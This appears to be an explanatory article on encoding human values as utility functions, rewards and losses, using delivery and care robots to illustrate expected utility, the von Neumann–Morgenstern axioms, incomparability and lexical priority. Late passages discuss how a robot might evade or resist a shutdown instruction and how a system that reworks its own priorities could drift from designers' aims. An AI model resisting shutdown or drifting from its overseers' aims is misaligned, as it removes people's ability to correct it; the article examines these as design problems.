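# Turning human values into utility functions and scores for autonomous systems and learning algorithms

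## Values, utilities, rewards and scores: what the words mean

Many machines, such as route planners and chess programs, choose by giving each option a number and taking the option with the best one. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the numbers, and when the machine's choices affect people, that rule has to represent what those people care about. Economists and philosophers call the rule a utility function, while engineers call it a reward, a cost, a fitness score or a loss, depending on their field. Writing such a rule draws on moral philosophy, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and machine learning. Part of the difficulty is much older than computers, since philosophers were trying to put numbers on good and evil in the 1720s.

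### From values to behaviour

A value system is the set of things a person or group holds important and how much each one matters. Several steps separate a value system from a machine's behaviour, and a pavement delivery robot is simple enough to show them all. These robots carry groceries and takeaway meals. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* cites an estimate of 28,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide in 2025. According to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center, the models in Jersey City travel at up to five miles per hour and weigh up to 55 pounds, which is enough to hurt somebody.

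Suppose the company running the robot values quick delivery and the safety of pedestrians. These values are too general to decide between outcomes until they are expressed as preferences, such as preferring to deliver a parcel late rather than knock somebody down. To compare outcomes that nobody has ranked in advance, a designer picks attributes, which are measurable features of an outcome that matter to the decision, such as the minutes a trip takes and the number of pedestrians the robot hits. A weight sets how much a change in one attribute counts against a change in the other. The attributes and weights together make up a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

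The number goes to an optimiser, a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest. In a robot, the optimiser usually searches over policies. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as slowing to walking pace whenever a person is within three metres. People nearby see only the resulting behaviour.

Most attributes are proxies, measurable quantities that designers use in place of what people care about. A count of collisions is a proxy for safety, but it stays at zero if the robot passes so close that an old man stumbles off the kerb.

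### Rankings and scales

Suppose a delivery robot's actions can have three outcomes. From worst to best, it knocks somebody down, delivers the parcel ten minutes late, or delivers it on time. Any three increasing numbers can represent this ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 999 and 1,000. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, not the size of the gaps between them. If the robot always knew what each action would lead to, ordinal numbers would be enough, because it could choose the action with the best outcome.

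A ranking of outcomes is not enough for a robot to choose between actions when the results are uncertain. Suppose a delivery robot ranks knocking somebody down as worst, delivering a parcel late as better, and delivering it on time as best. At a crowded crossing, waiting makes the parcel ten minutes late for certain, while pushing through gives a 99% chance of arriving on time and a 1% chance of knocking somebody down. The robot can label the outcomes with numbers and average them, weighted by probability. If the labels are 0, 1 and 2, from worst to best, pushing through averages 1.98 and waiting gets 1, so the robot pushes through. If they are 0, 999 and 1,000, pushing through averages 990 and waiting gets 999, so the robot waits. Both sets of labels express the same ranking, but they lead to opposite choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a similar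 example in which an even chance of 2 or 4 averages more than an even chance of 0 or 5, but averages less if the 5 is relabelled as 10, which an ordinal scale permits.

A machine that chooses under uncertainty therefore needs a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of the gaps mean something, as they do on a thermometer. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to build one out of preferences between gambles. Ask the company what chance of an on-time arrival, with a knocked-down pedestrian otherwise, would be exactly as acceptable as a certain ten-minute delay. Suppose the answer is 0.9999. Set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and the late parcel sits at 0.9999. The expected utility of an action is then the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

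Expected utility of pushing through = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Waiting scores 0.9999, so the robot waits. It would go only if the chance of hitting somebody fell below one in ten thousand.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility above by 100,000 and then subtracting 100,000 moves the on-time parcel to 0, the late one to −10 and the knocked-down pedestrian to −100,000. This changes no decisions, but each unit now equals one minute of delay. The company's answer implies that knocking down one pedestrian is as bad as 100,000 minutes of delay, or about 69 days. Many people would put the figure far higher, and some would refuse to name one. The method works only for preferences that meet certain consistency conditions, the axioms of utility theory.

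It also measures one party's preferences at a time. A pedestrian asked the same question would probably answer differently. Even if the two answers matched, the scales would have no common unit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One person's range might run from torment to bliss and another's from bad to slightly worse, and their choices among gambles could still be identical.

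### From measured pleasure to ranked preference

The first people who tried to calculate in ethics wanted to measure virtue, a more ambitious aim than measuring preferences. On the title page of *An inquiry into the original of our ideas of beauty and virtue* (1725), the Scottish moral philosopher Francis Hutcheson announced "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". He held that an action's virtue grows with the amount of good it produces and the number of people who receive it, so the best action brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number. But an immense evil to a few could outweigh a small good for many, which applies directly to weighing fast parcels against injured pedestrians. Hutcheson also wrote equations. The modern edition of his *Ideas of virtue and moral good* keeps one as a sample, g = b × a, which means that the public good an agent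 produces equals the agent's benevolence times the agent's abilities. The equations had no units or supporting data, and he dropped them from the final edition.

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, gave a fuller procedure in 1789, which later writers named the felicific calculus. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* the value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven circumstances:

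- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty or uncertainty
- its nearness or remoteness in time
- its fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow
- its purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not follow
- its extent, the number of people it reaches

One can judge an act by adding up the values of all the pleasures it brings to one affected person, immediately and later, and subtracting the values of all the pains. The same calculation is repeated for everyone else affected, and the balances are summed. Because certainty is one of the factors that determine the value of each pleasure or pain, the result is close to expected utility.

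Bentham did not expect anyone to follow this whole procedure before every moral judgement, but he thought judgements would be more exact the closer people came to it. He also acknowledged the difficulty with intensity, the hardest term to estimate. People who value a piece of land, he observed, consider how long they will hold it, how surely and how soon, but never the intensity of the pleasure they will get from it, because that depends on uses nobody can foresee. He offered no instrument for measuring intensity. Programmers have since written software that does his calculation, but a person has to enter the intensities.

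Economists adopted the word "utility" and gradually stopped using it to mean pleasure. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* summarises the standard account, in which William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras treated utility as cardinally measurable from about 1870. Vilfredo Pareto began the move from cardinal measurement to rankings around 1900, and John Hicks completed it in 1939. Economists lost little by the change, because a shopper's ranking of the possible baskets is enough to explain what she buys at given prices.

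The historian Ivan Moscati has corrected this story in two places. First, early economists thought of measurement as counting units, as one counts inches with a ruler, as Herfeld explains in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account*. Measuring this way requires a true zero, which a cardinal scale does not. Second, the modern notion of cardinal utility arrived later than the story implies. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) dates its arrival to the years from 1909 to 1944, during the turn to rankings.

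Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) then used choices among gambles to assign cardinal numbers to preferences. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a Name*, Morgenstern saw that the word "utility" was unfortunate, because it suggested a link to earlier economics that did not exist, but nobody had a better one. Leading economists misread the book as claiming to measure the quantity earlier economists had called utility, and people still confuse the two. In the modern sense, a robot's utility function records what somebody prefers and how strongly, as revealed by their choices among risks. It need not measure anyone's pleasure, and the robot needs no feelings to use it.

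### One role under several names

Engineers who build learning and planning systems arrived at the same kind of number in other ways. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) matches terms across several fields. Loss, the term used in neural network training, is the same kind of number with its sign reversed.

| Field | Score for the whole | Score for a part | Better when |
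|---|---|---|---|
| Utility theory | utility | – | higher |
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward | higher |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | – | higher |
| Planning and control | cost | cost | lower |
| Neural network training | average loss | loss on one example | lower |

The sign is a matter of convention, since minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative. Whether a number scores a whole outcome or only part of it matters more. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error and receives a reward after every step. The rewards from one complete run add up to the return, which corresponds to the utility of an outcome. The learning procedure looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

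For the delivery robot, let the reward be −1 for each minute and −100,000 for each pedestrian it knocks down. A one-mile trip takes 12 minutes at five miles per hour and 15 at four. Suppose the faster policy hits somebody once in 20,000 trips and the slower one once in 200,000. The expected returns are:

- Faster: −12 − 100,000/20,000 = −17
- Slower: −15 − 100,000/200,000 = −15.5

The slower policy has the higher return. If a designer cuts the weight on a collision to 10,000, the returns become −12.5 and −15.05, and the faster policy has the higher return, even though the streets and the robot are the same.

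Fitness is the score an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds solutions over many generations, uses to choose which candidates to keep and vary. It applies to a candidate as a whole. As Knox and colleagues point out, it may be an average over however many test runs the designer could manage, so a lucky candidate can outscore a better one. Some of these algorithms need only a ranking of two candidates at a time. But if each candidate's score is an average over risky runs, the numbers being averaged must still be cardinal.

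These scores also differ in how directly they represent the aim. Utility is meant to represent the aim itself. A reward may also include reward shaping, which is extra reward that a designer adds for intermediate behaviour to make learning faster. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only at the customer's door gets little guidance on the way there, so the designer might add a small reward for each metre of progress. That progress matters only as a means to the delivery, and unless the designer chooses the extra rewards carefully, they can change which policy scores highest.

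A loss function is usually further still from what people care about. It measures error, and training adjusts a neural network to make that error as small as possible. For the network that spots people in the robot's camera images, the loss measures the mismatch between its guesses and the correct labels. Unless the designer weights the errors differently, missing a child adds no more to the loss than missing a lamp post. A single robot can use several of these numbers, such as a loss for its vision and a cost function for its steering, with both influenced by the company's idea of a good delivery.

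### What an optimiser does with the number

An optimiser raises the number it receives and isn't penalised for sacrificing anything that number leaves out. Dario Amodei and colleagues, quoted by Knox and colleagues, write that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Knox and colleagues add their own example of a car whose score rewards progress towards the destination but doesn't include the passengers' experience. The car may well learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that make the ride miserable, because the passengers' discomfort doesn't lower its score.

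The delivery robot's score has two attributes, minutes and pedestrians hit. John Roberts, a Chicago resident, told reporters that people there often have to step into the street to get out of the robots' way (MyJoyOnline, *'We had to get out of the way'*), and his petition to suspend the robots gathered around 4,400 signatures. The score leaves out this inconvenience, and it also rewards the robot for causing it. If a robot holds its course and a walker gives way, the robot saves perhaps ten seconds and its score goes up. A score will likewise reward a machine for sacrificing any uncounted good that it can exchange for a counted one.

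A score can also leave out people who are not on the pavement. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on a red light, and a city bus braked hard to avoid it. Up to nine passengers were injured when people standing on the bus fell, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. A score based only on the number of pedestrians hit would not have included these injuries.

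However, the accident is poor evidence of a badly written score. The chief operating officer of Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have caused it to misread the signals, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. If so, giving safety more weight would have done little by itself, because a robot that mistakes a red light for green does not detect the risk. Such accidents are also rare by the company's own figures. Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026) reports these as 11 million deliveries over 24 million kilometres, including more than 4,000 successful crossings of the same junction.

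A designer who learns of the bus passengers and the walkers can add both to the score. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and various effects on the world outside, a category with no obvious end. Listing an attribute doesn't ensure that it is protected, because a proxy that tracks safety well enough in ordinary use can stop tracking it under strong optimisation. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law.

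## Checking whether the values fit on one scale

The delivery company could say what risk of a collision was as bad as a late parcel. Many people cannot answer such questions, and others give inconsistent answers, so a designer would be wise to check the method's consistency conditions before writing code.

### Four conditions and four questions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions for values to fit on one scale, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates them for machine learning. A person ranks gambles, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. A guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B means "A and B are equally good", and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

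Suppose a care home is buying a robot that steadies residents as they walk and takes them where they want to go. The robot's designer can turn each condition, or axiom, into a question for a resident.

| Axiom | Condition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Would you rather spend the afternoon in the garden or the lounge, or are they equally good? |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | You prefer the garden to the lounge and the lounge to your room. Do you prefer the garden to your room? |
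| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C | A coin toss may send you to your room whatever you choose. Would you still choose the garden over the lounge? |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | What chance of the garden, with your room otherwise, is exactly as good as the lounge for certain? |

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives every gamble a number in such a way that:

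- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B)
- the utility of a gamble is the expected utility of its outcomes

The "only if" half is the one designers tend to forget. If somebody's considered answers break one of the axioms, no function of this kind represents them, however long the designer searches. (Paying the number out as a reward after each step takes a fifth axiom, about time.)

The continuity question is the kind the delivery company answered. If the resident finds the lounge exactly as good as an 80% chance of the garden with a 20% chance of her room, the lounge scores 0.8 on a scale from her room at 0 to the garden at 1. If the dining room matches a 30% chance of the garden, it scores 0.3. Now offer her a coin toss between the lounge and the dining room. Independence lets the designer replace each place with its matching gamble, so her overall chance of the garden is

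0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

and the coin toss scores 0.55. Any gamble, however complicated, shrinks in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome, and she should prefer whichever gamble gives her the larger chance.

Real answers often break the rules. The French economist Maurice Allais described one case in 1953. Many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The only difference between the two pairs is that an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options shared, has become an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, changing a part that both options share cannot change which one a person prefers. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that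 anyone who writes a goal as a reward therefore gives up this kind of sensitivity to risk. The designer has to decide whether the residents who answer this way are making a mistake or care about certainty for its own sake.

Passing the tests isn't enough either. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) thinks that such violations are far from the worst problem with using utility functions to model human values. The theory treats a preference as a black box that turns situations into choices, without representing the reasons for those choices. In one of Sotala's examples, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their pointing would represent them as wanting fewer treats.

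### When neither option is better and they are not equal

Completeness allows indifference, so a resident who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it. Completeness fails when a resident neither prefers one fruit nor considers them equally good.

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, held that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026) applies this to machines in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that if Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for designers to find. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because options that serve very different values can still be easy to rank. As the philosopher Ruth Chang remarks in *Hard Choices* (2017), a lifetime's achievement is plainly better than a slice of apple pie, even though no unit measures both. The problem for a utility function arises with particular pairs of options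 where neither is better and the two are not equally good, which is called incomparability in the broad sense.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard example, a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The argument that such pairs exist turns on a small improvement, and it works just as well on the care robot. A resident, unsteady on her feet, tells the robot to let go of her arm. Consider two outcomes:

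- A: the robot lets go, and she stumbles and has a bruise for five days
- B: the robot keeps hold of her against her will, and she has no bruise

Her daughter thinks hard about it and cannot say that either A or B is better. We can test whether she finds them equally good by improving A slightly. In A+, the robot lets go and the bruise lasts four days. A+ is certainly better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But the daughter still cannot say that it is, so A and B are not equally good to her. Since any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, we cannot represent what she thinks by giving A and B a single number each.

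Chang uses a choice between desserts to answer the objection that one of the outcomes is better and the daughter doesn't know which. You taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find either dessert better than the other. Missing information can't be the explanation, because you are the authority on what tastes good to you now. She makes the same point about a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. The argument works well for tastes and pains but is less decisive for the daughter, who could be wrong about what her mother's refusal is worth. There, Chang relies on extending the lesson from the easy cases.

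Other philosophers explain apparent incomparability as vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and in those cases it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. John Broome, the leading defender of this view, argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist, and so rejects incomparability. His argument depends on a principle about comparisons to which critics have found many counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. The counterexamples don't affect the simpler argument that, because everybody already accepts that words are vague, we may not need a more mysterious explanation.

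Chang (2002), *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and they are too different to be exactly equal. She then considers a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse at each step, ending with one so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor, and making a sculptor slightly better surely can't make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics distrust this reasoning, and it does look uncomfortably like the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

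The designer's next step depends on which view is right. If the daughter is merely ignorant, a correct number exists and the designer should gather more information. If the word "better" is vague, the designer may choose a more precise meaning. If the outcomes are on a par, Chang thinks neither approach will work, and her reasons lead her to bring people back into the decision.

Incomplete preferences have a well-known drawback. Suppose a musician turns down a legal career, later swaps music for a slightly worse legal career, and then swaps that for a slightly worse musical one. Neither swap was for something worse than what she had, yet she ends up worse off than she began and might even pay to get her first career back. Broome suggests that someone who chooses music over law has also rejected every worse legal career, and should stick to that. A programmer could turn this into a rule that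 a machine never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. The machine would only need to keep a record of the options it has refused.

### Values that no amount of anything else can outweigh

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) distinguishes relative values, which help to pick the better of several acceptable options, from absolute values, which make an option obligatory or forbidden. People often describe safety in absolute terms, saying that no amount of comfort could justify a death. Taken literally, this gives safety lexical priority over comfort, so a system would compare two options on safety first and consider comfort only if they tie. John Rawls ordered his principles of justice this way, and some philosophers use such orderings to avoid impossibility theorems in population ethics.

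Lexical priority violates continuity. Suppose a resident prefers a cup of tea to no tea, and no tea to death. Continuity requires some gamble between tea and death to be exactly as good to her as no tea. If life has lexical priority over tea, she refuses every gamble with any chance of death, and when the chance is zero she prefers the tea, so no probability of death makes her indifferent.

Giving one value strict priority over another can also make a utility function impossible, even when nothing is uncertain. The mathematical economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954. Suppose safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, and any gain in safety outweighs any loss of comfort. If a function u represented this ordering, it would have to score full comfort higher than no comfort at each level of safety, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of safety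 could not overlap, because the least comfortable outcome at a higher level ranks above the most comfortable one at a lower level. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have a different fraction. But all the fractions can be put in a numbered list, and there are too many levels between 0 and 1 to list that way, so u cannot exist.

An engineer may shrug at this, because computers work with finite lists. If the robot counts deaths in whole numbers and scores comfort in whole points from 0 to 100, then

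u = comfort − 101 × deaths

ranks every certain outcome correctly, since one death outweighs the full range of comfort. The priority disappears as soon as the robot has to average over risks. An action that adds one point of comfort and has a probability p of killing somebody changes the expected utility by 1 − 101p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/101. The robot would accept nearly a 1% chance of killing a resident to make another resident one point more comfortable. Raising the weight to a billion lowers the acceptable risk, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

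Suppose the designer of a care robot forbids any action that might kill somebody. Every movement near a frail person carries some tiny risk of death, so the robot never leaves its charging bay. A softer rule is to choose the action with the lowest risk of death and consider comfort only to break ties. But two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so comfort almost never affects the choice. The robot will keep a resident in bed all day if bed is safer by one chance in a billion. Designers usually avoid this by ignoring risks below some threshold, which means that safety does not have absolute priority over comfort.

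### Duties and rights as utilities

The resident who told the robot to let go had a right to refuse, and many people would say the robot had a duty to respect that right whatever the outcome. A utility function ranks outcomes, so it isn't obvious that it can represent such a duty.

Some philosophers think a ranking of outcomes can accommodate many kinds of moral theory. To "consequentialize" a theory is to rewrite it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, does this by taking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and counting it in the ranking of outcomes. If breaking a promise is wrong, an outcome in which you have broken a promise ranks lower for that reason. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory.

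To represent a duty not to lie, the ranking has to include who lies and when. Suppose the robot can stop two nurses from lying to a patient by telling one lie itself. If the function subtracts a point for every lie, lying gets the higher score. Someone who believes in the duty would say that the robot must not lie anyway. To match that verdict, the function has to count only the robot's own lies. Even then, lying would score higher if one lie today saved the robot from telling two next week, so the function also has to give priority to lies told now. The "good" that the robot maximises is then relative to an agent and a time. The example suggests why Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, considered the difference between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories more important than the one between consequentialism and its rivals.

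S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a way to express an absolute duty not to lie as a value, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. This is close to useless for a machine that weights outcomes by their probability. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so an action with a 1% chance of ending in a lie scores exactly as badly as one with a 90% chance.

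Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, objects that if every moral theory could be turned into a form of consequentialism, the word would have no content. Brown defines consequentialism precisely and finds several kinds of theory that resist conversion. If a theory allows real moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, no ranking of a finite list of options can reproduce it, because at least one option always ranks highest and maximising permits choosing it. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against both Portmore and Brown that even agent-neutral value is consistent with agent-centred duties.

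A designer can ignore part of this dispute. Philosophers care whether lying is wrong because of its place in a ranking or for some other reason, such as respect for persons, but a robot's act can be right even if its reason for acting is odd. The designer can't ignore that the recipe starts from verdicts about which acts are right and derives a ranking from them, so it can't help anyone who doesn't already know the verdicts. The recipe also needs attributes that record who did what to whom and whether they agreed, because a function that contains only bruises and minutes can't represent a refusal.

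### Does every choice set a price?

Economists argue that even values people call incomparable or priceless are traded off in practice, because every choice implies a rate of exchange, and that it is better to choose the rate openly. The robot will either hold on to the resident or let go. If it lets go when this means a five-day bruise, it has treated her refusal as worth at least five days of bruising. Similarly, people who say that nothing could outweigh a life still drive to the shops for milk, which carries a small risk of killing someone.

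This is a strong argument against literal lexical priority, since hardly anybody lives as though the smallest risk of death outranked everything else. It is much weaker against incomparability, because a choice shows only what somebody picked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. A traveller who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it, found the two incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or started with no preference and talked herself into one. She buys the same ticket in each case, so a system that learns from ticket purchases will record a preference for Lisbon.

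Language model developers commonly ask annotators which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that the two can't be compared. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine that learns from her, because she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. They connect this to earlier work on a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. The robot has less reason to defer if it places too much confidence in its estimate of what the human wants and models her as irrational. Omitting a "can't compare" option could therefore, at least in theory, make a machine harder to overrule.

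### A set of utility functions

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of utility theory holds without completeness. Later theorists replaced the single utility function with a set of them. Option A is at least as good as B only if every function in the set gives A at least as much utility as B. If some functions give A more utility and others give B more, the options are incomparable.

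For the care robot, let each day of bruising cost one point. The family cannot name a single cost for overriding the resident's refusal, but they agree that anything from 3 to 8 points would be reasonable. The functions then give these verdicts:

| Bruise if the robot lets go | Refusal worth 3 | Refusal worth 8 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | let go | let go | let go |
| 4 days | hold on | let go | incomparable |
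| 5 days | hold on | let go | incomparable |
| 10 days | hold on | hold on | hold on |

Cutting the bruise from five days to four doesn't change the verdict, and neither did the daughter's answers. The robot can still act confidently at both ends of the table, where most of its decisions may well fall.

The set also settles a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose A and B are incomparable, and A+ and B+ are slight improvements on them. On a single coin flip, one gamble gives A+ for heads and B+ for tails, while another gives B for heads and A for tails. Whichever way the coin falls, the first gamble's prize is not better than the second's, because A+ and B are incomparable, and so are B+ and A. Yet the first gamble guarantees one of the improved prizes, A+ or B+, and Hare thinks you should take it. Every function in the set ranks the first gamble higher, because its average utility,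 (u(A+) + u(B+))/2, is larger than the second's, (u(A) + u(B))/2.

Wang proposes something similar for AI systems, using several reward models with slightly different weights. The system has a preference only when all the models agree, and a choice counts as hard when they disagree. Wang argues that common engineering methods cannot identify hard choices. One of them, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option unless another matches or beats it on every attribute. It would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is tastier, although nobody finds that choice hard. Measures of a model's uncertainty don't help either, since a model may also be uncertain when two options are equally good or when it has too little information about them. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang has not tested it.

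It is also unclear whether the argument covers the systems people now use most. Wang grants that it may not apply directly to language models, which generate text one piece at a time instead of maximising over real options. Wang thinks they only imitate a decision-maker. That distinction is hard to maintain when a language model can take real actions, such as booking a flight.

Spizzirri objects that such repairs postpone the problem. A system can store many weightings, but it eventually has to choose one action. To do so, it must use an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person, and Spizzirri thinks asking a person cannot scale. He is right that the set of weightings alone doesn't determine what the robot should do about a five-day bruise. But an arbitrary choice is a failure only if the values at stake require a particular action. The account of rational choice associated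 with the economist Amartya Sen treats an option as justified as long as no alternative is better. Holding on and letting go both meet that standard, and the robot still avoids every option that all the weightings rule out.

Choosing the ends of the range, 3 and 8, is a more awkward problem. A family that couldn't name one exact weight now has to name two. The difficulty grows with the number of attributes. Heylighen imagines someone with 24 criteria for buying a product, who must decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. A range from 1.5 to 3 would represent that hesitation fairly. But with 24 wide ranges, the functions will seldom agree on which of two close options is better, and the robot may be unable to compare the options in most of its interesting choices.

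### A list of numbers in order of priority

Lexical priorities need a different repair. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of a word, can represent preferences that no single number can. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* extends the idea to risk by averaging each entry in the list separately. A robot with an absolute duty not to lie could then score each action as

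(−probability of lying, expected comfort)

and compare the second entry only when the first is tied. An action with a 1% chance of a lie now beats one with a 90% chance, which the infinite penalty could not manage.

Benavoli and colleagues want to use such lists to keep machines under control. They consider a robot that should do useful work but shut down when told to. If obedience and usefulness are two terms in a sum, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. They therefore put the shutdown instruction first in the list, so that no amount of useful work can compensate for evading it. Lexical priority is more promising here than for the risk of death, because an instruction is clearly either obeyed or disobeyed, and most ordinary actions will tie. But if the first entry is a probability of obeying, tiny differences can break those ties, and the robot should abandon any task to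 raise that probability by one in a billion. This is the same problem as with the robot that never leaves its charging bay, and the designer will again want to round small differences to zero.

### Leaving hard choices to people

Chang would rather have machines recognise hard choices than resolve them. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that nothing about the options themselves forbids you to toss a coin if you are uncertain, if the options can't be compared at all, or if the words are vague. But she says you may never toss a coin on the grounds that the options are on a par. You can instead commit to one of them. In her view, putting your will behind an option gives you a reason to choose it that you didn't have before, and over time such commitments make you the person you are.

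If that is right, the machine lacks something that better data won't provide. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) conclude that Chang's proposal of breaking ties by commitment does not carry over to robots. Goodman (2021) similarly argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that several definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them, after which a machine can apply it.

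*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and a group of engineers are building such systems. In recruitment, for example, software would rank applicants as usual until it reached two who were on a par. It would then flag the pair to the hiring committee, which would decide which values mattered most for the job, and that answer would shape later decisions. The project uses toy models, so it has yet to tackle the hard part of telling real parity from a close call or a lack of information.

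Wang accepts that hard choices exist but doubts that people should always make them. The ban on coin tosses looks too strict for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, where picking at random seems sensible. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each of them to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. The care robot has perhaps half a second before the resident falls. Wang also considers letting machines rework their own priorities as people do. He takes it as a fact that no current system can do this as autonomously as a person, and warns that a system with that ability might drift from its designers' aims.

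People can still make the hard choice beforehand by setting a rule. The resident can decide that she would rather risk a week's bruise than have a machine hold her against her will, and the robot can apply her decision every time she stumbles. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues in the United States did something similar for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each policy they recorded the total deaths, the differences in access between regions, the distances travelled and how sick the recipients were. They discarded every policy that another one beat on every measure and left the choice among the rest to the people responsible for transplant policy. Once those people settle on a penalty for distance, the algorithm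 can rank the patients for each new liver by itself.

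## Choosing the attributes and setting their weights

Suppose a resident's preferences pass the tests for fitting on one scale. The care robot's designer still has to write the utility function, and the usual procedure has six steps:

1. Name the values at stake.
2. Ground each value in something the robot can measure or predict.
3. Scale each measure from 0 for the worst case to 1 for the best.
4. Ask people how much each measure should count.
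5. Multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results.
6. Check the totals against cases where everybody agrees on the answer.

Say the robot takes a resident to lunch every day, and her family names safety, independence and punctuality. The designer grounds safety in the chance of a fall, independence in the share of the walk she makes without the robot holding her, and punctuality in minutes late. Another home might ground independence in who picks the route, and its robot would behave differently in the name of the same value. At worst, a trip carries a 1% chance of a fall, the robot holds her all the way, and she arrives 20 minutes late. At best, she runs no risk, walks unaided and arrives on time. A 0.5% chance of a fall therefore rates 0.5 for safety. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, three ways of getting to lunch score as follows:

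| Option | Safety (0.5) | Independence (0.3) | Punctuality (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk walk, robot holding her | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Slow walk, unaided | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Wheelchair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

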